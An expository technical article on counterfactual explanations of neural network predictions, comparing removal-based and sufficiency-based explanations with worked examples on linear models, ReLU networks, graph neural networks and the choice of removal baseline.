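# Counterfactual explanations for neural networks: finding inputs whose removal changes the prediction

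## What it means for removing an explanation to change the prediction

A counterfactual explanation of a neural network's prediction is a set of inputs whose removal changes that prediction. The inputs may be the words of a document, the pixels of an image or the bonds of a molecule. Each explanation covers a single prediction, such as a model's decision to block a particular web page or refuse a particular loan. Many popular explanation methods also select a small set of inputs, but they use other criteria, so removing the set may not change the prediction.

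A classifier assigns each input one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers, including neural networks, first compute a score for each class and then use the scores to make a decision. With two classes, the decision depends on whether one class's score reaches a threshold. With more than two, the classifier picks the class with the highest score. Removing part of an input can therefore change the score a lot without changing the class. For example, if a spam filter has a threshold of 0.5, deleting a word that lowers the spam score from 0.99 to 0.60 still leaves the email classified as spam.

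Researchers built many of the methods in this field for graph neural networks (GNNs), which classify graphs or their nodes by passing information along edges. In a GNN that predicts whether a molecule causes mutations, the atoms are the nodes and the bonds are the edges. Each atom starts with a list of numbers that encodes its element. Each layer updates an atom's list by summing or averaging the lists of its bonded neighbours, combining the result with the atom's own list, and applying a learned function. After three layers, an atom's list reflects atoms up to three bonds away. The network then pools all the atoms' lists into one, and a final layer turns that into a score for each class. An explanation is usually a set of edges, such as the bonds of one chemical group. Removing an edge means that no information passes along it in any layer.

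### Keeping the explanation, and removing it

Write x for the input, N for the set of all its parts (the words, pixels or edges), and c for the class that the classifier C gives it, so that C(x) = c. Removing a part means replacing it with its removal value: zero, a mean, or the absence of an edge. The removal values together form the baseline. For any set S of parts, let keep(S) be the input in which S stays as it was and everything else takes its removal value, and let remove(S) be the input in which only S takes its removal values. Then:

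- S is **sufficient** if C(keep(S)) = c.
- S is **counterfactual** if C(remove(S)) ≠ c.
- A counterfactual set S is **irreducible** if C(remove(T)) = c for every proper subset T of S.

Removing S is the same as keeping only the rest of the input. So S fails the removal test exactly when the rest is sufficient for the prediction.

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) uses a small example to show how much the two tests can differ. Three inputs A₁, A₂ and A₃ all equal 1, and removing an input sets it to 0. The system decides "yes" when the score A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃ is at least 1. The full input scores 22.

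| Set S | Score when only S is kept | Score when S is removed | Sufficient | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A₁} | 1 | 11 | yes | no |
| {A₂} | 1 | 11 | yes | no |
| {A₃} | 0 | 2 | no | no |
| {A₁, A₃} | 11 | 1 | yes | no |
| {A₂, A₃} | 11 | 1 | yes | no |
| {A₁, A₂} | 2 | 0 | yes | yes, irreducible |
| {A₁, A₂, A₃} | 22 | 0 | yes | yes, but A₃ is superfluous |

Five of the seven sets fail the removal test, and four of those five are sufficient. The Shapley value, a standard measure of importance, averages how much an input adds to the score over every order in which the inputs could be added. The third input has the largest Shapley value, 10 compared with 6 for each of the others, but it never affects the decision. It raises the score only when A₁ or A₂ is present, and then the score has already reached the threshold.

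The removal test entered machine learning through text. In 2014 Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, defined an explanation as a minimal set of words whose removal from a document changes its class. "Minimal" here means that removing only some of the words leaves the class unchanged, though a different, smaller set of words in the document might also change it. Their main application was a system that keeps advertisements off objectionable web pages. In one of their explanations, a page would no longer be classified as adult content if the words "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult" were removed. Such sites often open with a welcome notice asking visitors to confirm their age, which would explain why "welcome" is in the set.

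Martens and Provost defined explanations only for a class of interest, not for the default class. A page with no evidence of objectionable content gets the default class, so removing every word from a blocked page unblocks it. The page must therefore contain some irreducible set of words whose removal unblocks it. If the system allowed a page, deleting words may never change its classification. The useful question is then what the page lacks, which Martens and Provost treat as a different problem.

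### The conditional behind the test

The test applies a conditional that philosophers had long studied: if X had not occurred, Y would not have occurred. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, built a theory on this conditional, which he took from a remark of Hume's. In his theory, when two events both happened, the later one causally depends on the earlier one if it would not have occurred without it. Applying this definition requires a way to determine what would have happened. Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, had proposed considering a possible world where the "if" clause is true and which otherwise differs minimally from the actual one. The conditional is true if its second clause holds in that world. Lewis compares worlds by overall similarity, and on his account the conditional is true if making both clauses true takes less of a departure from actuality than making the first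 true and the second false.

Philosophers have worked on how to measure that departure ever since. Most of the difficulty goes away for a classifier because, as Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out, anyone can change the input and observe the output. We still have to choose the removal value, which determines what "X had not occurred" means. The answer also applies only to the model. If a credit model refuses a loan because of a low income, we can't conclude from this whether low income causes people to default.

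Stalnaker observed that adding to the "if" clause of a true conditional can make it false. "If this match were struck, it would light" can be true while "if this match had been soaked overnight and struck, it would light" is false. Likewise, removing more inputs can undo a change of class, so a set that contains a counterfactual set need not be counterfactual itself. Suppose that a fraud detector gives a card payment two points for being made abroad and one for being made at a casino, subtracts one because the cardholder had reported a trip, and flags the payment if the total is at least one. The total is two, so the detector flags the payment. Removing the foreign location lowers the total to zero, and the detector no longer flags the payment. Removing the trip report as well raises the total to one, and the detector flags the payment again.

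### When two causes are each enough

The classic difficulty for the conditional is overdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) mentions a victim whom several assassins shoot at the same moment. If any one of them had held fire, the victim would still have died, so by the simple test none of the shots was a cause. Lewis set such symmetrical cases aside because he had no firm opinions about them to test a theory against. They are harder to set aside when explaining a neural network, because documents repeat themselves, images show many parts of the same object, and a molecule may contain the same chemical group twice. In the table above, A₁ and A₂ correspond to two of the assassins.

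The best-known response is the definition of actual causes that Halpern and Pearl first published in 2001 and present in *Causes and Explanations* (2013). They describe a situation with variables and structural equations, which specify how each variable depends on others, so that one can set a variable by hand and compute what follows. In their standard example, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have been enough to burn the forest down. Their definition allows the test to be run under a contingency, in this case that the match was never dropped. The fire then depends on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the match.

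*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) lets one hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had, which narrows the contingencies allowed when testing for a cause. Suppose lightning strikes and a match is dropped, and either would start the fire. Because the match did fall, removing the lightning alone makes no difference. The cause is now the lightning and the match together, and each is part of a cause. If the fire had needed both, each would have been a cause by itself. The definition also excludes anything inessential from a cause, so dropping a cigarette and sneezing is not a cause of a fire when dropping the cigarette would be enough.

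Halpern's later answer has the same form as an irreducible counterfactual set. Both give one pair of inputs when either input suffices, and two single inputs when both are needed. But Halpern also allows intermediate events to be held fixed. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle. But if we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hit it, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw counts as the cause. The removal test reruns the whole computation without holding anything inside the network fixed, so a back-up route that played no part in the original prediction can still keep the prediction the same.

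### Three things with one name

Authors use "counterfactual explanation" for three different things, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others.

Martens and Provost explain a prediction by *removing evidence*. Their explanation is a set of inputs, and each input has exactly one alternative, its removal value. Fernández-Loría and colleagues extended this approach from deleting words to replacing inputs with any value fixed in advance, such as the population mean.

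*Changing inputs to any other values* is more permissive. A set of inputs qualifies if some combination of new values for its members changes the class while all other inputs stay the same. Researchers who compute explanations with logical solvers call an irreducible set of this kind a contrastive explanation. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that outputs 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1 or when x₃ is 1. The input (1, 0, 0) gets class 0, and setting either x₂ or x₃ to 1 would change that, so {x₂} and {x₃} are both contrastive explanations. If removal means setting to zero, there is no counterfactual set, because x₁ is the only input that isn't already zero and setting it to zero doesn't change the class.

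Even when a prediction can be changed either by removing inputs or by changing them freely, free changes can often do it with fewer inputs. Halpern discusses an election that one candidate wins by 17 votes to 2. The other candidate would have won if eight of the winner's supporters had switched sides, which corresponds to changing inputs freely. If supporters had only stayed at home, which corresponds to removing inputs, it would have taken sixteen. Any set of inputs that passes the removal test also passes the free-change test, provided the removal values are ones the inputs can really take.

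*The nearest differently classified point* is the sense that reached lawyers and policymakers, through Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Their model sentence tells an applicant that the bank refused a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, and that with £45,000 it would have made the offer. The explanation is a complete alternative input x′ with specific values in it. To find it they minimise

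λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f is the model's output, y′ the output wanted and d a distance. They raise λ step by step until the output comes close enough to y′. For d they suggest adding up the changes in all the features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies in the data, which favours changing few features.

The explanation then depends on how distance is defined. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) calls this definition a key challenge, since features on different scales are rarely comparable. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades, then looked for the nearest point that would lower one student's slightly above-average prediction to the average. The student had an earlier grade average of 3.1 and an entrance-exam score of 39. Under plain squared distance, the nearest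 point had a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. When they adjusted for the spread of each feature, it had a grade average of 3.0 and an exam score of 34.0. The removal test needs no distance, but its result depends on a similar choice, that of the removal value.

### Why "necessary" is the wrong word

A counterfactual set can have members that are not individually necessary for the decision. In the table, {A₁, A₂} is irreducible, yet the decision stays the same if only one of them is removed. Some of the literature still calls such sets necessary, and Ignatiev and colleagues mention "necessary reasons" as another name for contrastive explanations. The term is harmless when there is only one counterfactual set and it has one member.

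The word "necessary" is also misleading when there are several counterfactual sets. Suppose a bank's system flags a card payment, and removing either the foreign location or the fact that the money went to a casino would clear it. A cardholder who hears that the location was "necessary" will probably conclude that the flag can be lifted only by resolving the location. In the election, 24,310 different groups of eight supporters could have reversed the result by switching, and for every such group there is another with no member in common, so no particular group is required. Removing the whole of a counterfactual set is enough to overturn the prediction when everything else stays in place.

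### What a change of class adds to a list of important inputs

An importance list for a refused loan might rank income first and loan size second. Fernández-Loría and colleagues observe that the applicant can't tell from such a list whether changing either one would have been enough, whether both would have to change, or whether even changing both would have failed. In one of their credit examples, the removal test replaces removed values with the population mean and gives three separate sets, each of which would reverse the refusal: the loan amount, the annual income, and both ends of the applicant's credit-score range together. The applicant learns that an average income, with the rest of the file unchanged, would have secured the loan. If the lender recorded the income wrongly, the applicant now has reason to think the error mattered, but someone still has to run the correct figure through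 the model, because the true income may not be the average one.

Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one next time. They argue that if the nearest differently classified point changes a person's race, the decision depended on race, but that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, since another might change it. Both points also apply to removal, though the first requires the removed set to be irreducible. If race belongs to an irreducible set, removing only the other members leaves the decision unchanged, and removing race as well overturns it.

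The removal test helps a developer mostly by showing where to stop in a list of important features. In *A Comparison of Instance-level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2020) imagine a model that guesses a user's gender from the films they have watched. An importance list ranks the films. The removal test identifies three of them, "Die Hard", "Taxi Driver" and "Mission Impossible", and without these three the model would no longer have predicted "male".

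Weights can also fail to show how inputs combine, even when they are computed for the decision rather than the score. Fernández-Loría and colleagues compare the rule in the table, under which A₁ or A₂ is enough for a "yes", with a rule that requires both. The Shapley values for the decision are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 under both rules, but the counterfactual sets differ. The first rule gives the single set {A₁, A₂}, while the second gives two sets, {A₁} and {A₂}. If the "yes" is a false alarm, a developer has to deal with both inputs under the first rule, but with only one of the two under the second.

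## Why inputs that preserve a prediction can be removed without changing it

Many methods for explaining a GNN pick out the part of the graph that correlates most strongly with the prediction. Two widely used ones, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, look for edges that share as much information with the prediction as possible. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks*, Bajaj, Chu and colleagues (2021) argue that removing the subgraphs such methods find usually doesn't change the prediction. They attribute this to the "high non-convexity of GNNs" but don't show how it follows. They then train an explainer to find subgraphs whose removal does change the prediction.

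These explanations do often fail, but non-convexity can only be part of the reason, because linear models fail in the same way and their class regions are always convex.

A *class region* is the set of all inputs that a model assigns to a certain class. It is convex if every straight line segment between two of its points stays inside it, so a disc is convex but a ring isn't. Convexity of the score function is a different property, and even when the score function is convex, inputs that preserve a prediction can sometimes be removed without changing it. The simplest example below uses the larger of two numbers, which is a convex function of them.

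A *factual explanation* is a set of inputs that a method selects because they preserve the prediction, whether or not removing them would change it. When the method succeeds, the explanation is a sufficient set. We can then ask when a sufficient set is also counterfactual.

### When every sufficient set is counterfactual

Let the inputs be numbers, with x the original input and b the baseline. At every position, one of keep(S) and remove(S) has the original value and the other has the removal value, so

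keep(S) + remove(S) = x + b.

The point halfway between them is therefore (x + b)/2, whichever set S we choose.

Now suppose that the class region is convex and that this midpoint lies outside it. Then keep(S) and remove(S) cannot both be in the region, because convexity would put their midpoint there too. If S is sufficient, keep(S) is in the region, so remove(S) is outside it and S is counterfactual. This holds for every S, so any sufficient set that a method finds for such a prediction passes the removal test.

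For an image with a black baseline, the midpoint is the same image at half brightness. For a graph, it is the same graph with every edge at half weight, which a GNN can process if it accepts edge weights. If running the model once on the midpoint gives a different class, and some sufficient set still fails the removal test, the class region can't be convex. If the midpoint keeps the original class, the guarantee doesn't apply, and a failed removal test isn't evidence for or against convexity. I expect many image predictions to fall into this second case, since a classifier that recognises a dog will usually recognise it at half brightness.

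### Three models with two inputs

If x = (1, 1) and b = (0, 0), the midpoint is (0.5, 0.5). The table lists the predictions of three models that each classify x as "yes".

| Input | max(x₁, x₂) > 0.5 | x₁ + x₂ > 0.5 | x₁ = x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), nothing removed | yes | yes | yes |
| (0, 1), first input removed | yes | yes | no |
| (1, 0), second input removed | yes | yes | no |
| (0, 0), both removed | no | no | yes |
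| (0.5, 0.5), the midpoint | no | yes | yes |

In the maximum model, either input is sufficient and neither is counterfactual. The class region contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their midpoint, so it isn't convex. This case fits the account of Bajaj and colleagues exactly.

The sum model is linear, so its class region is everything on one side of a straight line. This region is convex, but either input is again sufficient and neither is counterfactual. The guarantee fails because the midpoint is inside the region. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.2 puts the midpoint outside. One input alone then no longer reaches the threshold, so the only sufficient set is the pair, which is also counterfactual.

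The maximum model and the sum model agree on all four inputs that the removal test can produce. They differ at the midpoint, which is not one of those inputs. Someone who sees only the removal results can't tell which model produced them, and so can't attribute a failure to non-convexity without further evidence.

In the equality model, removing either input alone changes the class, but removing both leaves it unchanged. Each single input is therefore an irreducible counterfactual set, while the pair isn't counterfactual. The class region is the line x₁ = x₂, which is convex but contains both the midpoint and the baseline.

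### Surplus evidence

The sum model fails because the original input has more evidence than it needs. For any linear score f, the scores obey the same identity as the inputs:

f(keep(S)) + f(remove(S)) = f(x) + f(b).

Suppose the class requires a score of at least t. Both scores on the left can reach t only if f(x) + f(b) is at least 2t, which means the original input's score must exceed t by at least as much as the baseline's score falls short of it. Otherwise, every sufficient set is counterfactual.

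The overdetermination in the assassins example also occurs in a spam filter that adds one point for each of six suspicious words and flags an email that scores two or more. If an email contains all six words, any two are enough to flag it. Removing those two leaves four, so the email is still flagged. It stays flagged until five of the six are removed. With n such words and a threshold of k, keeping any k words preserves the prediction, but changing it requires removing n − k + 1. Removing a sufficient set of k words therefore changes the prediction only if k is more than half of n.

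A highly confident prediction is often hard to explain with a short counterfactual set. With the extra evidence that raises the confidence, fewer inputs are enough to preserve the prediction, and more must be removed to change it.

Surplus evidence doesn't guarantee that inputs that preserve a prediction can be removed without changing it. That also depends on how the evidence is spread across the inputs. If the rule is 10x₁ > 0.5, the midpoint is deep inside the class region, but keeping only x₁ preserves the prediction and removing x₁ changes it, because the rule uses no other input.

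### What a non-linear model adds

If the midpoint is outside the class, every sufficient set in a linear model passes the removal test. In a model whose class region is non-convex, such as the maximum model, a sufficient set can still fail it.

A larger removal can undo a change even in a linear model, although this is sometimes attributed to non-convexity. The fraud detector described earlier is linear, and removing the trip report as well as the foreign location brought its flag back because the report had counted against the flag. In a linear model, only removing an input that counts against the class can restore it, and the weights identify those inputs. In the equality model, the effect of removing an input depends on the value of the other input. Removing x₁ takes (1, 1) out of the class "equal" but brings (1, 0) back into it. The region for "not equal" is non-convex, with one part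 on each side of the diagonal, and removing both inputs from (1, 1) one at a time enters this region and then leaves it.

The same problem can affect sufficient sets. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, call a classifier monotonic if adding more of the original image to a sufficient set never changes the class, and they show that image classifiers are not monotonic. In their example, ResNet50 recognises a ladybug from a small set of pixels. Restoring 10 or 20 more pixels (the paper gives both figures) changes the class to "eft", a young newt. Restoring the whole photograph changes it back to "ladybug".

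In a monotonic classifier, every sufficient set shares at least one input with every irreducible counterfactual set. Suppose a sufficient set S and a counterfactual set T had no inputs in common. Removing T would leave all of S in place, along with any other remaining inputs. In a monotonic classifier this preserves the class, so T would not be counterfactual. A factual explanation of a monotonic model may therefore be incomplete, but it always includes part of any set of inputs whose removal would change the prediction.

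Without monotonicity, a sufficient set and a counterfactual set can have no inputs in common, as in the fraud detector with three inputs. The casino payment alone scores one point, which is enough for a flag, so it is a sufficient set. Removing only the foreign location clears the payment, so the location is a counterfactual set. A cardholder given the sufficient set as an explanation would learn only about the casino, but removing the casino would leave the payment flagged.

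Ranking inputs by their individual effects can also fail. In a linear model with two classes, removing inputs in order of contribution, largest first, reaches the other class with as few removals as possible. This doesn't hold for the rule max(x₁, x₂) + 0.3x₃ > 0.5, with all three inputs equal to 1 and removal values of 0. Removing x₁ or x₂ alone doesn't lower the score, and removing x₃ lowers it by 0.3. The ranking therefore puts x₃ first, although x₃, like A₃ in the earlier example, never affects the decision. The only irreducible counterfactual set is {x₁, x₂}, and the ranking scores both of these inputs at zero.

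Kelly and Chockler give an example in which the same pixels count both for and against a class, so no single number can represent both effects. ResNet50 classified a photograph as a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. It classified one set of the photograph's pixels alone as a washbasin with a confidence of about 0.76. Adding a second set lowered the confidence back to 0.6, even though the network also classified that set alone as a washbasin.

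Graph neural networks (GNNs) behave similarly. In *GNNX-BENCH* (2023), Kosan, Verma and colleagues compared methods for explaining GNNs, building each explanation by adding the edges the method scored highest first. Longer explanations were not always more likely to preserve the prediction. On Mutag, a dataset of molecules, PGExplainer's explanations sometimes got worse as they grew. Kosan and colleagues say this happens because the effect of adding an edge depends on which edges are already there, which a fixed score per edge can't capture.

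### How removal moves an input to another linear piece

Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) show why this happens. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit in the first layer has a flat boundary between the inputs that switch it on and those that leave it off. Later layers add boundaries that can bend where they cross earlier ones. All inputs that produce the same on/off pattern form one convex piece of the input space, and on that piece the whole network is a single linear formula. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) explains that n units allow at most 2ⁿ patterns, many of which no input produces, and that flipping one unit in a pattern gives a neighbouring piece.

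The maximum model makes a convenient example. For inputs that are never negative, a network with two ReLUs computes it:

score = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂).

At the input (1, 0.9), removing x₁ doesn't change the class, even though the score there depends only on x₁. Both units are on, and the score simplifies to x₁, so by this formula removal would bring the score to zero and change the class. But removal moves the input to (0, 0.9), where the first unit is off and the score is x₂, which is 0.9. The first formula is exact for small changes to x₁, but removal is a large change that moves the input to another piece of the same class.

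Real networks have very many pieces. The maximum number grows exponentially with the number of layers and inputs, according to *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024), although in trained networks the pieces near the data tend to be fairly simple. Exact counts are hard to compare because papers use different definitions of a piece, only some of which require it to be connected or convex. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) shows that these definitions are not equivalent.

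*PICE* (Villani, Albini and colleagues, 2024) treats such a network as a lookup table that finds the piece containing the input and applies that piece's formula. It also cuts the pieces along the decision boundary so that each resulting piece has a single class. A class region is then the union of all the pieces with that label. Each piece is convex, but a union of convex sets often isn't, as with two partly overlapping discs. The region can even consist of separate parts. A survey, *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), cites a 1989 proof that two layers are enough to produce such a region.

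For a GNN, each piece is linear in the node features while the edges stay fixed. Every layer multiplies by the edge weights, so with several layers the score generally isn't linear in those weights, even if every unit keeps its on/off state. Removing edges can therefore change the score in ways that the linear formula for the original graph doesn't capture.

A trained network's class region can be non-convex. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports a test on all the photographs of ships that an image classifier had labelled correctly, in which a straight line was drawn between each pair by blending one photograph into the other pixel by pixel. On 89% of the lines, every blend was still classified as a ship, but on the other 11% some blend wasn't, so the region wasn't convex. It did connect all the ships, since chains of lines inside it linked each one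 to every other. The midpoint argument, however, concerns the line between two partly removed versions of the same photograph, and the share of those lines that leave the class could be higher or lower.

### Why convexity inside the network doesn't help

A classifier's last layer usually computes each class's score as a linear function of the values in the layer before it. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) uses this to show that each class's region in that last hidden layer is always convex. If one class scores higher than another at two points, the difference between their scores is positive at both points. Because that difference is linear, it is also positive everywhere on the line segment between them.

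They also measured convexity in earlier layers, using models of images, text, audio, human movement and blood cells. They took pairs of examples that a model had put in the same class, computed ten evenly spaced points between their internal representations, and ran the rest of the network on those points. In a pretrained model of human movement, about 80% of the points kept the class at the first layer examined, and all did at the last. Training a model further for its task generally made the regions more convex.

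The midpoint guarantee can't be applied in the last hidden layer, as the two-unit network shows. Its internal values are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂), and the network predicts "yes" when h₁ + h₂ > 0.5, which is a convex region in terms of h₁ and h₂.

| Input | Internal values (h₁, h₂) | h₁ + h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the original | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 0), the baseline | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0), only x₁ kept | (1, 0) | 1 |
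| (0, 1), x₁ removed | (0, 1) | 1 |

Halfway between the original and the baseline, the internal values are (0, 0.5), and their sum of 0.5 is just outside the class. If the guarantee carried over, keeping x₁ and removing x₁ could not both give "yes". But halfway between those two, the internal values are (0.5, 0.5), and their sum of 1 is well inside the class. The two pairs have the same midpoint in the input space, because each input takes its original value once and its removal value once, but the ReLUs make their midpoints differ in the hidden layer. The explanation {x₁} therefore fails the removal test even though the region is convex and the midpoint between the original and the baseline is outside it.

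High convexity in the earlier layers isn't conclusive either, because Tětková and colleagues interpolated between real examples, whereas the removal test uses inputs with parts missing, which may not resemble anything in the training data.

### How much redundancy researchers have found

The theory shows several ways factual explanations can fail, but not how often they do. Image classifiers seem to need very little of an image. Kelly and Chockler used a search tool called ReX on three networks and three sets of photographs, and the sufficient sets it found took up about 4% of the image on average. The other 96% might still contain evidence for the class.

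After part of an image is removed, the rest often still contains enough evidence for the same prediction. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) divides images into patches and searches for minimal sets of patches that are sufficient for a confident classification. It found about two such sets per image when the sets could not overlap, and about five when any two could share one patch. If two sufficient sets don't overlap, removing one leaves the other intact. The class can still change, because additional pixels can interfere, as in the ladybug example, but a change is much less likely. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) shows one image with three different minimal sufficient sets for the same class. In some images studied for *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a small patch was enough for a classification, yet removing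 it didn't reduce the network's confidence.

Kosan and colleagues removed factual explanations from graphs and counted how often the predicted class changed. It seldom did, though it changed more often as they removed more edges. They also ran GNNExplainer three times on the same GNN with different random seeds, requesting ten edges each time. On a large set of molecules labelled as mutagenic or not, the overlap between runs was equivalent to about six shared edges out of ten. On graphs of actors who had appeared in films together, it was about three. The explanations preserved the prediction about equally well from run to run, so Kosan and colleagues conclude that several explanations of similar quality exist for one prediction.

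They then removed the explanations from the graphs and trained a new GNN on what was left. The new GNN often performed about as well as the original. This is good evidence that the data contain the class information more than once. It is weaker evidence about the original GNN, which may not have learned to use the class information that remained.

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) measured how the effects of removals combine inside Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in about 100 million single cells. A second network had converted Geneformer's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which matched known biological processes. Kendiukhov set related features to zero, separately and together, and measured the effect on features in a later layer. For two features, the joint effect was 74% of the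 sum of the separate effects. For three features from the same process, it was 59%. Across 5,000 measurements with three features, the joint effect was clearly smaller than the sum in 4,703 cases and larger in only 7. The three-feature results come from only eight groups of features.

Kendiukhov calls this redundancy, but it differs from the redundancy that makes the removal test fail in the maximum model. There, removing either input has no effect and removing both has a large one, so the joint effect is *larger* than the sum. A joint effect smaller than the sum means that the separate effects overlap. This happens when a result needs both features, because removing either one already destroys it, or when one feature acts through the other. The second explanation is plausible here, since each group combined features from an early, a middle and a later layer. The study removed internal features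 rather than inputs, and measured changes in other internal features rather than in a predicted class, so it doesn't show how often removing a set of genes from the input would leave a prediction unchanged. It does give another reason to distrust rankings of single removals, because adding up the separate effects would have overstated the joint effect in Geneformer but understates it in the maximum model.

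## Choosing what it means to remove an input

Most neural networks can't run with part of the input missing, so anyone who tests an explanation must first decide what to replace that part with. Removing the same inputs can change the predicted class under one removal method and leave it unchanged under another.

Suppose a lender's model approves a loan when the score

income + 5 × (years in job) − 20 × (missed payments)

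is at least 50, with income in thousands of pounds. An applicant earns 40, has spent six years in the job and has missed no payments. The score is 70, so the model approves the loan. The average applicant earns 35, has spent five years in the job and has missed 1.5 payments. The table gives the applicant's score and the decision after removing one input.

| Input removed | Zero baseline | Mean baseline |
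|---|---|---|
| Income | 30, refused | 65, approved |
| Years in job | 40, refused | 65, approved |
| Missed payments | 70, approved | 40, refused |

Replacing either income or years in the job with zero changes the decision, but replacing the payment record with zero doesn't. When inputs are replaced with their means, only the payment record changes the decision. Both columns are correct, but the zero column compares the applicant with someone who has no income or no time in the job, while the mean column compares them with someone average. The zero baseline can't remove the clean payment record because its value is already zero. *GInX-Eval* (2023), which proposes a test for explanations of GNNs, notes the general problem that scoring by replacement favours inputs that are far from the baseline.

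The baseline also affects whether a counterfactual set exists. In this example, an all-zero applicant scores 0 and an average one scores 30, so removing every input leads to a refusal with either baseline. If the average applicant had missed only 0.4 payments, the average score would be 52, and replacing any set of inputs with their means could not change the approval.

### The question behind each operation

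*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 explanation methods all work by removing inputs, and listed 14 ways they do it. The table below gives the most common ways, and some that apply only to text or graphs.

| Operation | What would the model predict if... |
|---|---|
| Set the input to zero | this value were zero? |
| Use the mean or a typical value | this input were ordinary? |
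| Blur part of an image | the fine detail here were gone? |
| Fill the gap with a generative model | something else plausible were here? |
| Average over plausible values | we didn't know this input? |
| Delete a word | the text were shorter by this word? |
| Use a mask token | there were a word here, but an unknown one? |
| Delete an edge | these two nodes had no direct link? |
| Set a node's features to zero | the node kept its links but had blank features? |

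Covert and colleagues argue that blurring doesn't fully remove the original pixels, because the blurred pixels still depend on them. A blurred mountain, for instance, is still recognisable.

Averaging the model's output over plausible values of an input differs from inserting the input's average value. If a switch is on (1) in half the data and off (0) in the other half, its mean is 0.5, a value the switch never takes. To average over plausible values, we run the model once with 0 and once with 1 and average the two outputs. Removal then produces several altered inputs instead of one, so we test whether the averaged output favours a different class.

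One can draw the plausible values from the whole dataset, or only from cases that match the inputs we keep. If K is the set of inputs kept and x_K their values, the second option gives

F(x_K) = E[f(X) | X_K = x_K],

the model's expected output given what we still know. Covert and colleagues argue that only this option is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. If we know part of an input, our prediction should be the average over all the ways to complete it, weighted by how likely each one is. In practice this average is hard to compute, so most methods approximate it.

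Averaging over the values a removed input could have had, given the other inputs, can hide what the model uses. Suppose a dataset records the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the model uses only the Celsius value. If we remove that value, the Fahrenheit value still determines it, so the average includes only the original value and the prediction stays the same. Drawing Celsius values from the whole dataset would reveal the dependence, but it would create impossible records, such as 5°C alongside 86°F.

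There are more options for text. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares five: deleting the word, replacing the numbers that represent it with zeros, replacing it with a mask token, averaging the model's predictions over possible replacement words, and stopping the rest of the network from attending to the word's position.

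### When the change of class comes from the damage

The main objection to removing parts of an input is that the result may be unlike anything in the training data. If a network stops classifying a photograph as "dog" when a grey square covers the dog's head, the cause may be the missing head or the square itself. The objection also applies to sufficient sets, often more strongly, because keeping only a small set means replacing almost the whole image.

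Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy an image classifier can lose when pixels are removed and it wasn't trained on such images. ResNet-50 normally classifies 76.68% of the ImageNet test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information for the task, but the original network couldn't use it.

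In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small square patches of ImageNet photographs to see what such a network predicts instead. As more patches went black, ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". A grid with random black squares looks like a crossword, so this is good evidence that the network was classifying the pattern of black patches. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first.

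This makes the removal test too easy to pass. Jain and colleagues applied it to LIME, a popular method that ranks regions of an image by switching them off in many combinations. They removed the top regions under each of four rankings: LIME's for the network itself, LIME's for a second network of the same design, LIME's for a network of a different design, and a random one. For ResNet-50, the prediction changed about equally often under all four. A developer who saw only that removing LIME's regions changed the class would therefore have learned almost nothing. LIME's rankings also depended heavily on the fill colour. Across eight colours, the top regions overlapped hardly more than random selections would.

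Vision transformers can avoid this problem because they cut an image into patches and process each as a separate token, so one can leave out a patch's token without replacing it. When Jain and colleagues did this, the transformer mostly kept its prediction until large parts of the image were gone. Removing patches in the order LIME ranked them for that network changed the prediction faster than following the other three rankings.

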